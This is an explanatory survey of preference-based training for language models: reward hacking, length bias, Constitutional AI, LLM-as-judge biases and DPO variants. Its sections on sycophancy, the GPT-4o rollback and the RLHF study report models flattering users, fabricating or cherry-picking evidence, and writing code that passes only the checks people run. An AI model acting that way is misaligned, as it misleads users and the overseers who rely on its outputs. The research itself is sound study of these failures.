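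The definition is strict, as they acknowledge. One wrongly ranked pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never come near either policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead starts from a base policy and assumes that the proxy and the true reward correlate on that policy's behaviour. It defines reward hacking as ending up with less true reward than the base policy had. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as the less strict definition. On the curves above, hacking in this sense begins well after the peak, when the true reward falls below its starting level.

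*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that keeping the policy near the reference model can fail completely as a protection. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The result depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

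Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x² under the reference model. A policy could produce errors above 10,000 in one of every thousand responses, which would raise its average reward by at least 10. The KL divergence would be about 0.001 × log(0.001 / 0.00000001), or 0.01. With errors above a million, one response in 100,000 is enough for the same increase, at a divergence of 0.0002. The policy can therefore raise its average reward without limit at almost no penalty, while its responses are on average no better than before. If the chance of an error above x is e^(−x) instead, the first of these policies requires a divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed in this way and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty leads to ever higher true quality, provided quality has no upper limit.

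The theorem shows that such harmful policies exist, but training may not find them. The two open reward models that the team examined looked mostly light-tailed. A deliberate search for high-scoring nonsense found a string so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would produce a divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Capping the reward also rules out the heavy-tailed case. However, the guarantee for light tails assumes that errors are independent of quality, and real errors are not. Reward models make systematic errors, the best documented of which is favoring longer responses.

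### Longer answers

OpenAI's summarisation work had already found a reward model that favoured long summaries. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of PPO's benefit came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: WebGPT (human choices between answers to questions), Stack (votes on technical answers) and RLCD (machine-made preferences about dialogue). On WebGPT, the average response grew from 100 tokens to 230.

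The team then compared rewards before and after training among responses of similar length. On WebGPT, 2% of the reward gain remained, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. They also trained policies without a reward model, rewarding only closeness to a target length. The table shows how often each policy's responses beat those of the original fine-tuned model, according to LLM judges.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
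|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of 8 original responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The judges may favor long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight responses was longer than the length-trained policy's output and still did worse. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty steered the policy away from padding and towards more descriptive text.

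No correction for length bias worked in every setting. Balancing the WebGPT data so that longer responses no longer won more often removed the reward model's length bias, but cut its accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, balancing did not remove the bias. Rescaling the reward during PPO cut WebGPT responses to 128 tokens with almost no drop in win rate, but on RLCD the resulting policy won only 41% of comparisons with standard PPO. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward stopped the policy from learning at all on two of the three datasets. For direct methods, the 2024 scaling study found that a length correction did not reduce overoptimisation and might have made it worse.

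### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a false belief. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

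To see whether human preferences were responsible, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, then fitted a model to predict people's choices from these features. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though people also favored truthfulness. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

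The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. In a test on 266 common misconceptions, it scored sycophantic responses written to be as convincing as possible above corrections that gave no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections with an explanation higher than the sycophantic responses, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable on harder misconceptions, so more labels from non-experts might not fix the problem.

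Optimising against this reward model with best-of-n sampling reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured, while reinforcement learning increased some kinds. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. Inserting a request for truthful answers into the conversation that the reward model scored made best-of-n less sycophantic, but its answers were still far less truthful than if a perfect scorer had chosen them.

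*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that chosen responses in three preference datasets were only somewhat more validating than rejected ones. Ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Preference data can still reward flattery in particular settings, but the evidence does not support blaming it for sycophancy in general.

### Convincing people of wrong answers

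Length and flattery are easy to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training also produces errors that people miss. One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argue for the choice. For this task, the team trained policies against two reward models, one built from public chatbot comparisons and the other from judgements of such arguments. The other task was to write a program. The reward was for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check code with a few simple tests.

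Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten programming students had ten minutes to judge each program. Training raised their approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the model was right.

| | Evaluators' error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
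| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than random guessing, accepting wrong answers 65% of the time, up from 41%. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read and failed only on cases people didn't test. A detection method that was almost perfect at finding a deliberately planted flaw in another model did no better than chance here.

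The policies had only about 7 billion parameters. The time limits were also tight for the material, so people with more time would catch more errors. But hurried judgements are common in preference data, and this experiment suggests that a reward model that predicts them perfectly would still reward persuasive mistakes.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the company had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

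The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users may give a thumbs-up because a response agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The company did not publish an experiment separating the effects of the changes, so how much the thumbs data contributed is unknown.

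OpenAI's tests before the launch had mostly looked good. A small group of trial users seemed to like the new model, but such trials also relied on thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so they shared the new reward's bias. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy to weigh against the favourable results, and it released the update. It later promised to add such a test and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look positive.

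## Language models start to judge other models, 2022 to 2024

In December 2022 Anthropic trained an assistant partly on comparisons made by a language model instead of by people. Within months, other groups were using GPT-4 to grade finished chatbots. Lambert notes that the same set-up works for both training and grading.

### Training on written principles

Anthropic's earlier harmlessness data had taught its assistant to give flat refusals, and it was hard to see what else the data taught, since nobody can read tens of thousands of comparisons and work out what they add up to. *Constitutional AI* replaced the human harmlessness labels with judgements based on a short list of written principles, which the researchers called a constitution. Its first stage produces examples to imitate:

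1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt written to provoke bad behaviour. Asked for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
2. The software asks the model to identify anything harmful in its answer. The model writes a critique, which points out that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. The software asks for a rewrite without the harmful content, and the new answer advises against hacking.
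4. Critique and revision repeat until there are four revisions, each guided by a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.
5. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

The team ran this on 182,831 prompts. People wrote about 42,000 of them, and a model wrote the rest. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and with large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked about as well. The team kept the critiques because they gave some view of the model's reasoning.

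In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. Another language model then receives a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, one principle and the two responses as options. One principle asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The preference label is the probability the model gives to each option, so it can record a 70% preference as well as a certain one. The team added these labels to 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained one reward model on the mixture and ran reinforcement learning as before.

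Graded labels limit how far apart the reward model scores two responses. If the label is p, the Bradley–Terry loss is smallest at a score gap of log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0.85 for a 70% preference and 4.6 for a 99% one. A label of 100% pushes the gap up without limit. Graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the judging model reasoned in writing before it answered, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, so the team restricted them to between 40% and 60%, which capped the gap at 0.41. Without the cap, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

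Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than assistants trained on human harmlessness labels, and it was almost never evasive. With too much training, however, it scolded users or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts.

The comparison with human labels was uneven because the AI evaluators were told to prefer thoughtful replies to evasive ones, while the human labels came from an earlier period when workers had no such instructions. The experiment shows that rewriting a few sentences of instructions can change what a model learns without a new round of labelling, but not how AI and human labels compare under the same instructions.

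Anthropic still trains on written principles, though the document has grown from a list into a long description of character. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, and lists several Claude models among the contributors. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the company uses the text directly in training, to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. The constitution relies more on reasoning from principles than on rigid rules, but it keeps some absolute bans, such as on helping with bioweapons.

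Ranking responses continues the second stage of the 2022 method. In separate experiments, Anthropic trained a base model on documents that other models had written about Claude's intended character, including fictional stories and discussions of who Claude is, and then on a small set of chat transcripts. This training doesn't require a judge to apply the principles to individual answers.

### AI labels against human labels

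In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) directly compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Anthropic had not done. For each of three tasks, the Google team trained two small policies in the same way from the same starting model. One used a reward model trained on human labels, and the other used a reward model trained on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger Google model. Human evaluators judged the results.

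| | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

When evaluators compared the two policies directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. The team estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. Training on both kinds of labels did not improve on training with human labels alone.

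PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human label on 78% of the summary pairs. This figure isn't comparable with the slightly lower agreement between people in the same dataset, from OpenAI's summarisation work, because Lee and colleagues tested the model only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with the human label 63% of the time. Evaluators still preferred the policy trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time, not clearly worse than the 71% for the policy trained on the large model's labels. The smallest model's random mistakes may have averaged out over many labels.

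The team also tried replacing the reward model with a language model that scored each response from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each, then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. If the model puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the average before rescaling is 7.4. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time to those from a policy whose reward model had learned from the same small labeller. This may be partly because a reward model goes out of date as the policy's responses change. For helpful dialogue, training improved the policy even though it started as the same model as the scorer.

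Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, turned this into a repeating process. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade answers. In each later round, the model wrote four responses to every new prompt and graded them out of five, and the researchers used DPO to train it on the best and worst of the four. The grading prompt awarded points one at a time for qualities such as relevance and usefulness. The grades depended heavily on the prompt's wording. An earlier version of the model matched human rankings on 65% of pairs with this prompt, but on only 27% with another five-point prompt.

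After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, a test that uses GPT-4 as judge, had risen from 10% to 20%. The initial grading examples, which came from human rankings, had raised the model's agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two rounds raised it only to 81.7%. Most of what the model learned about judging therefore still came from people.

The responses more than doubled in average length, and GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so the AlpacaEval gain overstates the improvement by an unknown amount. However, the researchers also favoured the later versions when they judged responses to 50 prompts blind. Mathematics and logical reasoning barely improved, which led Yuan and colleagues to conclude that the method mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has. A later variant, Meta-Rewarding, also trains the judge by having the model grade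 its own gradings. The reason, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), is that if the judge stays the same while the policy improves, the feedback stops helping and invites reward hacking.

### GPT-4 as a grader

Older automatic measures of text quality counted the words an answer shared with a reference answer. This works badly for open-ended requests, which have many good answers. In 2023 several groups turned to GPT-4 instead. Yang Liu and colleagues proposed G-Eval, which used GPT-4 to grade generated text. AlpacaEval used GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed baseline model's answers.

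Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested systematically whether language models' verdicts match human ones. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with A. Six models answered all the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order swapped. The researchers counted a win only if GPT-4 preferred the same answer both times, and counted a changed verdict as a tie.

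| First-turn agreement | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Ties excluded | 85% | 81% | 50% |

The widely quoted result that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time comes from the second row, which excludes ties. Excluding them removed 36% of the votes behind the GPT-4 figure. These were the closest cases, including those where GPT-4's verdict depended on the order of the answers. Later studies of judges often use kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement.

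GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other, but this doesn't show that it judges better than a person. A judge that tends to side with the majority will agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If three people vote A, A and B, for example, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Agreement also ranged from about 70% when the models being compared were similar in quality to nearly 100% when they were very unequal, so adding weak models to a test raises a judge's agreement rate.

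When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed that person GPT-4's explanation. People called the explanation reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their vote 34% of the time. The study can't show whether this was because the explanations pointed out things people had missed or because they were simply persuasive.

### Position, length and self-preference

Zheng and colleagues also defined several biases and devised a test for each. Position bias is a tendency to favour the response shown first, or the one shown second, whatever its quality. To measure it, they had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, which gave pairs of similar quality. They then asked three judges to compare each pair in both orders.

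Verbosity bias is a tendency to favour longer responses even when they are no better. To test for it, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information. They put the reworded items before the originals, so that each answer repeated every point in its list. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Preferred the padded answer |
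|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 30% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 50% | 91% |
| Claude v1 | 24% | 75% | 91% |

The position test deliberately used answers that even people could not always tell apart. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 with those from the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it gave the same verdict in both orders 99% of the time. Asking in both orders is a simple remedy for position bias, but it takes twice as many queries. Showing GPT-4 three examples of good judgements raised its consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same.

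A judge shows self-preference when it scores its own output higher than other text that people consider equally good. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both models also favoured some other models, and the researchers considered their data too limited to determine whether the judges had a self-preference.

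Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models prefer their own writing. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people summarised 2,000 news articles, and each model compared its own summaries with the others, seeing each pair in both orders. If two models judged the same pairs of summaries without bias and agreed on quality, their average preferences for their own work would add up to 100%. For every pair of models the total was higher, so at least one of the two was favouring itself. The experiment had no human ratings of quality, so it can't show how much of any one model's preference was undeserved.

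The researchers then asked whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles raised their accuracy above 90%, and self-preference rose in step with recognition. In another test, the team labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring whichever summary carried their own name, but on the other the swap made no clear difference. Panickssery and colleagues regard the results as evidence, but not proof, that recognition causes self-preference.

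Self-preference doesn't always change a ranking. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, while the other two judges gave it 32.7% and 28.2%, but all three ranked the models in the same order.

### Correcting AlpacaEval for length

AlpacaEval calculates a model's win rate over 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the model's answer is better than the baseline's, and the win rate is the mean of these probabilities. The software randomises the order of the two answers, but the original version did not adjust for their length. Dubois and colleagues showed how much length mattered by changing only how much detail they asked the baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, to give.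 Its win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. It assumes that

P(model wins) = sigmoid(model term + length term + instruction term)

The model term is a single number for how much better or worse the model is than the baseline. The length term is a coefficient times tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the length differences). The function tanh flattens out towards 1, so the first extra paragraph counts for more than the tenth. The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The calculation then runs as follows:

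1. Fit one regression to the judge's verdicts on all models in the leaderboard, to estimate the difficulty of each instruction.
2. Keep those difficulties fixed and fit the remaining coefficients for each model separately. Adding a new model then leaves the old scores unchanged.
3. Set the length term to zero, compute the predicted chance of winning on each instruction, and average.

For example, suppose a model has a model term of −0.5 and a length coefficient of 1, and the instruction term is left out. If its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.76 and the model wins 57% of the time. Removing the length term lowers its win rate to 38%.

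With this correction, the baseline's score ranged only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. The models that fell furthest in the ranking were mostly open models trained on preferences, which fits the suspicion that their developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers. The correction also raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, where 1 means an identical order.

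The method treats the whole effect of length as bias, so it also lowers the score of a model whose answers are longer because they are more complete. It also created a new way to cheat, which is to cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and keep only the strong ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributes the losses to the answers' short length. This raised one model's score from 3.7% to 25.9%, and a penalty on large length coefficients reduced it only to 12.2%. Other researchers found in 2024 that giving the same irrelevant response to every instruction could score highly on automatic leaderboards.

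### Answers that are right or wrong

GPT-4 also had trouble grading mathematics, including problems it could solve. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a customer buys books for $100, $90 and $90. GPT-4 gave the correct total of $280 when asked directly. But when asked to compare two wrong answers, $115 and $295, it added the same three numbers, got $295 and judged the second answer correct.

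In one test, GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, seeing each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgements. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced this to 6, although it sometimes copied an error from the answers it was judging. Having it solve the problem separately and then giving it that solution as a reference reduced it to 3.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built a larger test, *JudgeBench*, on the idea that a model that often gets a question wrong will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions that had at least one right and one wrong answer. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so a judge couldn't rely on differences in style or favour its own work over another model's. They also removed answers that an automatic check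 had rejected only because of their format. This left 350 pairs: 154 on academic knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

A judge sees each pair of answers in both orders. It earns credit if it picks the right answer twice, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. GPT-4o scored 56.6% when prompted to write its own answer first. Trained reward models scored between 59% and 64%, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025).

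Tan and colleagues describe many strong models as only slightly better than random guessing. That is somewhat harsh, because a judge that guessed independently each time would be right in both orders on only 25% of pairs. The pairs may also be unusually hard for GPT-4o, which generated them. Even so, a judge that misjudges more than 40% of such pairs is a poor source of reward for difficult reasoning, and this encouraged later work on judges trained to reason.

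### Chatbot Arena and its critics

JudgeBench checked judges against known answers, but most open-ended requests have none, so researchers relied on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that the Zheng team launched in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for one before the site reveals their names. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month. Its operators turned the votes into Elo ratings, which follow the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, so a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the time.

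*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) treated Arena votes as ground truth for testing judges. Dubois and colleagues called the votes a "silver standard", because internet users may respond to surface features and miss factual errors. A judge that agreed perfectly with the votes would have the same weaknesses.

By April 2025, investors were also using the ratings to assess billions of dollars of investment, according to Willison (2025) in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*. Willison was writing about a paper by researchers at Cohere Labs, Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that a handful of companies could test several private versions of a model on the site, publish the best result and withdraw the rest, and that one company had tested 27 versions.

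This is best-of-n sampling with the Arena score as the proxy reward. If all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after the launch would correct that error, but they would not correct for a company choosing the version that best suits Arena voters, if those voters want different things from other users.

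In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena thanked the critics, promised improvements and disputed several facts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had put the share of open models on the leaderboard at 8.8%, while LMArena gave 40.9% from its own published statistics. That correction bears on how far the site favoured companies with closed models, but not on the argument that choosing the best of many private results inflates a score.

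## Training on preferences without a separate reward model, 2023 to 2026

Until 2023, the usual way to train on comparisons from people or LLM judges was to fit a reward model and then run PPO, which requires four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. The policy must also keep generating new responses during training, which is slow. In May 2023, Rafailov and colleagues proposed Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs only the policy and the reference model. It trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, much like supervised fine-tuning.

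### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective:

policy probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

This formula gives the best policy for a known reward. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to give the reward for which a given policy is best.

1. Take the logarithm of both sides: log(policy probability) = log(reference probability) + reward / β − log Z.
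2. Solve for the reward: reward = β × log(policy probability / reference probability) + β log Z. Nobody can compute Z.
3. Subtract the reward of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. Both respond to the same prompt, so they have the same Z, and β log Z cancels. If L stands for log(policy probability / reference probability), the gap in reward is β × (L of chosen − L of rejected).
4. Put this gap into the Bradley–Terry formula: P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(β × (L of chosen − L of rejected)).
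5. Take the negative logarithm, as in training a reward model:

DPO loss = −log sigmoid(β × (L of chosen − L of rejected))

This is the reward-model loss with the score replaced by β × L, the policy's implicit reward. The implicit reward is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely.

The earlier example with two possible responses provides a check. The rewards were 0 and 1, and at β = 1 the best policy raised the probability of the better response from 20% to 40.5%. Its implicit rewards are −0.30 and 0.70, both 0.30 below the true rewards, so the gap between them is still exactly 1.

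Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. As in reward-model training, pairs ranked in the wrong order get more weight. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

The value of β matters a great deal. At β = 0.1, predicting the chosen response with 95% confidence requires a gap in L of 29, so the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's must grow by a factor of more than a trillion. For 300-token responses, that is an increase of only about 10% per token.

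### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between the two values of L. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so both values are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. At β = 0.1, very different changes can then reduce it by the same amount:

| L of chosen | L of rejected | Probability of chosen | Probability of rejected | Loss |
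|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | unchanged | unchanged | 0.693 |
| 1 | −1 | × 2.7 | × 0.37 | 0.598 |
| −1 | −3 | × 0.37 | × 0.05 | 0.598 |

In the last row, the policy has become less likely to give either response. Probabilities add up to 1, so other responses must have become more likely, and the preference pair contains no information about how good those are.

Training on preferences can lower the probability of the chosen response, an effect that Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Several groups had already observed it and blamed limited model capacity or the complexity of long responses. Razin and colleagues showed that it can happen with a single prompt and one-token answers. They trained three small models to prefer one word over another when asked whether they agreed with a statement. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No"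 over "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and sharply raised that of "Yes".

A simplified example shows how this can happen. A language model scores each word by comparing the word's vector with the model's internal state. Suppose each vector is a single number that measures how negative the word is, and suppose training changes only the internal state. "No" has a lower number than "Never", so training the model to favour "No" over "Never" moves the state away from negativity, and "Yes" gains most because it has the lowest number of the three.

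| | Never | No | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| Probability before | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Probability after one step | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

"No" was 18 times as likely as "Never" and is now 49 times as likely, so the loss has fallen. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but Razin and colleagues proved that the words that gain most are still those whose vectors point in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. When the two words have similar meanings, the shared part of their vectors cancels out, and the difference can point almost anywhere.

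Displacement is often harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as lowercase "yes" became more likely. Direct methods also improve scores on many benchmarks despite displacement.

In a test on refusals, DPO made two models much more likely to comply with unsafe prompts. The team had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each prompt, marked refusals as better than compliance, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. Its refusal rate on those prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both models already refused most of the prompts, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals, and training the models to prefer one refusal over another made compliance more likely.

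To find the pairs responsible, the team compared the model's internal states as it processed the two responses in each pair. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses by this measure raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding a fine-tuning term that directly rewards the chosen response also kept the refusal rate from falling, but raised it less. Counting how many characters differ between the responses did not identify the harmful pairs.

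### IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO

DPO led to dozens of variants, most of which change one part of the loss. The table lists four of the best known. In it, A is a response's average log-probability per token, and z is β times an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model.

| Method | Loss | Data | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log sigmoid(β × (L of chosen − L of rejected)) | Pairs | Yes |
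| IPO | (L of chosen − L of rejected − 1/(2β))² | Pairs | Yes |
| KTO | 1 − sigmoid(βL − z) if good, 1 − sigmoid(z − βL) if bad | Single responses | Yes |
| ORPO | Fine-tuning loss on chosen − λ log sigmoid(log-odds of chosen − log-odds of rejected) | Pairs | No |
| SimPO | −log sigmoid(β × (A of chosen − A of rejected) − γ) | Pairs | No |

Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues at DeepMind proposed IPO in 2023 because most datasets label each pair only once. A single label looks like a 100% preference, and the DPO loss for it keeps falling as the gap in L grows, so even a large β can't keep the policy near the reference model. IPO sets a finite target for the gap, which is 5 at β = 0.1, and the loss rises again beyond it.

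KTO, from Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues (2024), trains on responses individually marked good or bad instead of on pairs. Users often give a single response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down but rarely compare two. The method is named after Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. In KTO's loss, z is that reference point.

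ORPO and SimPO, also from 2024, don't use a reference model, which saves memory. Jiwoo Hong and colleagues designed ORPO to combine fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. They had noticed that fine-tuning on chosen responses also makes rejected ones more likely, because the two are similar. The second term of the loss counteracts this. SimPO, from Yu Meng and colleagues, replaces L with A because a model generates text using its own probabilities, not their ratio to a reference model's. Averaging over tokens also removes a penalty on length. For example, a 200-token response with an average log-probability of −0.8 has a total of −160, while a 100-token response with an average of −1 has a total of −100. The longer response has the higher average but the lower total. The margin γ is the minimum amount by which the chosen response should beat the rejected one.

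None of these changes is certain to remove the basic weakness. The IPO and SimPO losses still depend only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO as well as DPO. Their analysis does not settle whether KTO and ORPO have the same problem, although ORPO's fine-tuning term works against it.

### Is DPO equivalent to training with a reward model?

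Rafailov and colleagues proved that every reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model has an equivalent of the form β × L for some policy. DPO and RLHF should therefore arrive at the same policy. The proof allows the policy to be any probability distribution over responses, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it cannot represent many of these distributions.

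Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, constructed a small example where this matters. Three responses, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities in the ratio e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, and no value of θ raises both A and B relative to C.

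Now suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. People prefer A, so DPO raises θ to put A ahead of C, and B, the best response, loses probability. RLHF avoids this. With enough data, even the rare comparisons involving B teach the reward model the right scores, and the policy then lowers θ because B is worth more than A. At β = 2 the outcomes are:

| | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
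|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO | 51% | 19% | 31% | 1.88 |
| RLHF | 23% | 45% | 32% | 2.13 |

DPO can make a policy worse than it was before training, even with unlimited data and no labelling errors. Gopalan and colleagues showed that DPO picks the policy whose predicted preferences come closest to the true ones, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. If the policy can't match all the preferences, the result depends on which pairs people compare.

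A policy with one parameter is an extreme case that doesn't show how large the effect is in a network with billions. Gopalan and colleagues also tested a corrected method, AuxDPO, which adds variables to the loss to fit rewards the policy can't express. On real language models, it consistently matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did, which suggests that the problem is not confined to toy cases.

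Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, raise a different objection, which concerns the reference model. They argue that the equivalence holds only if, for every pair,

log(reference probability of chosen / reference probability of rejected) > −(reward gap) / β

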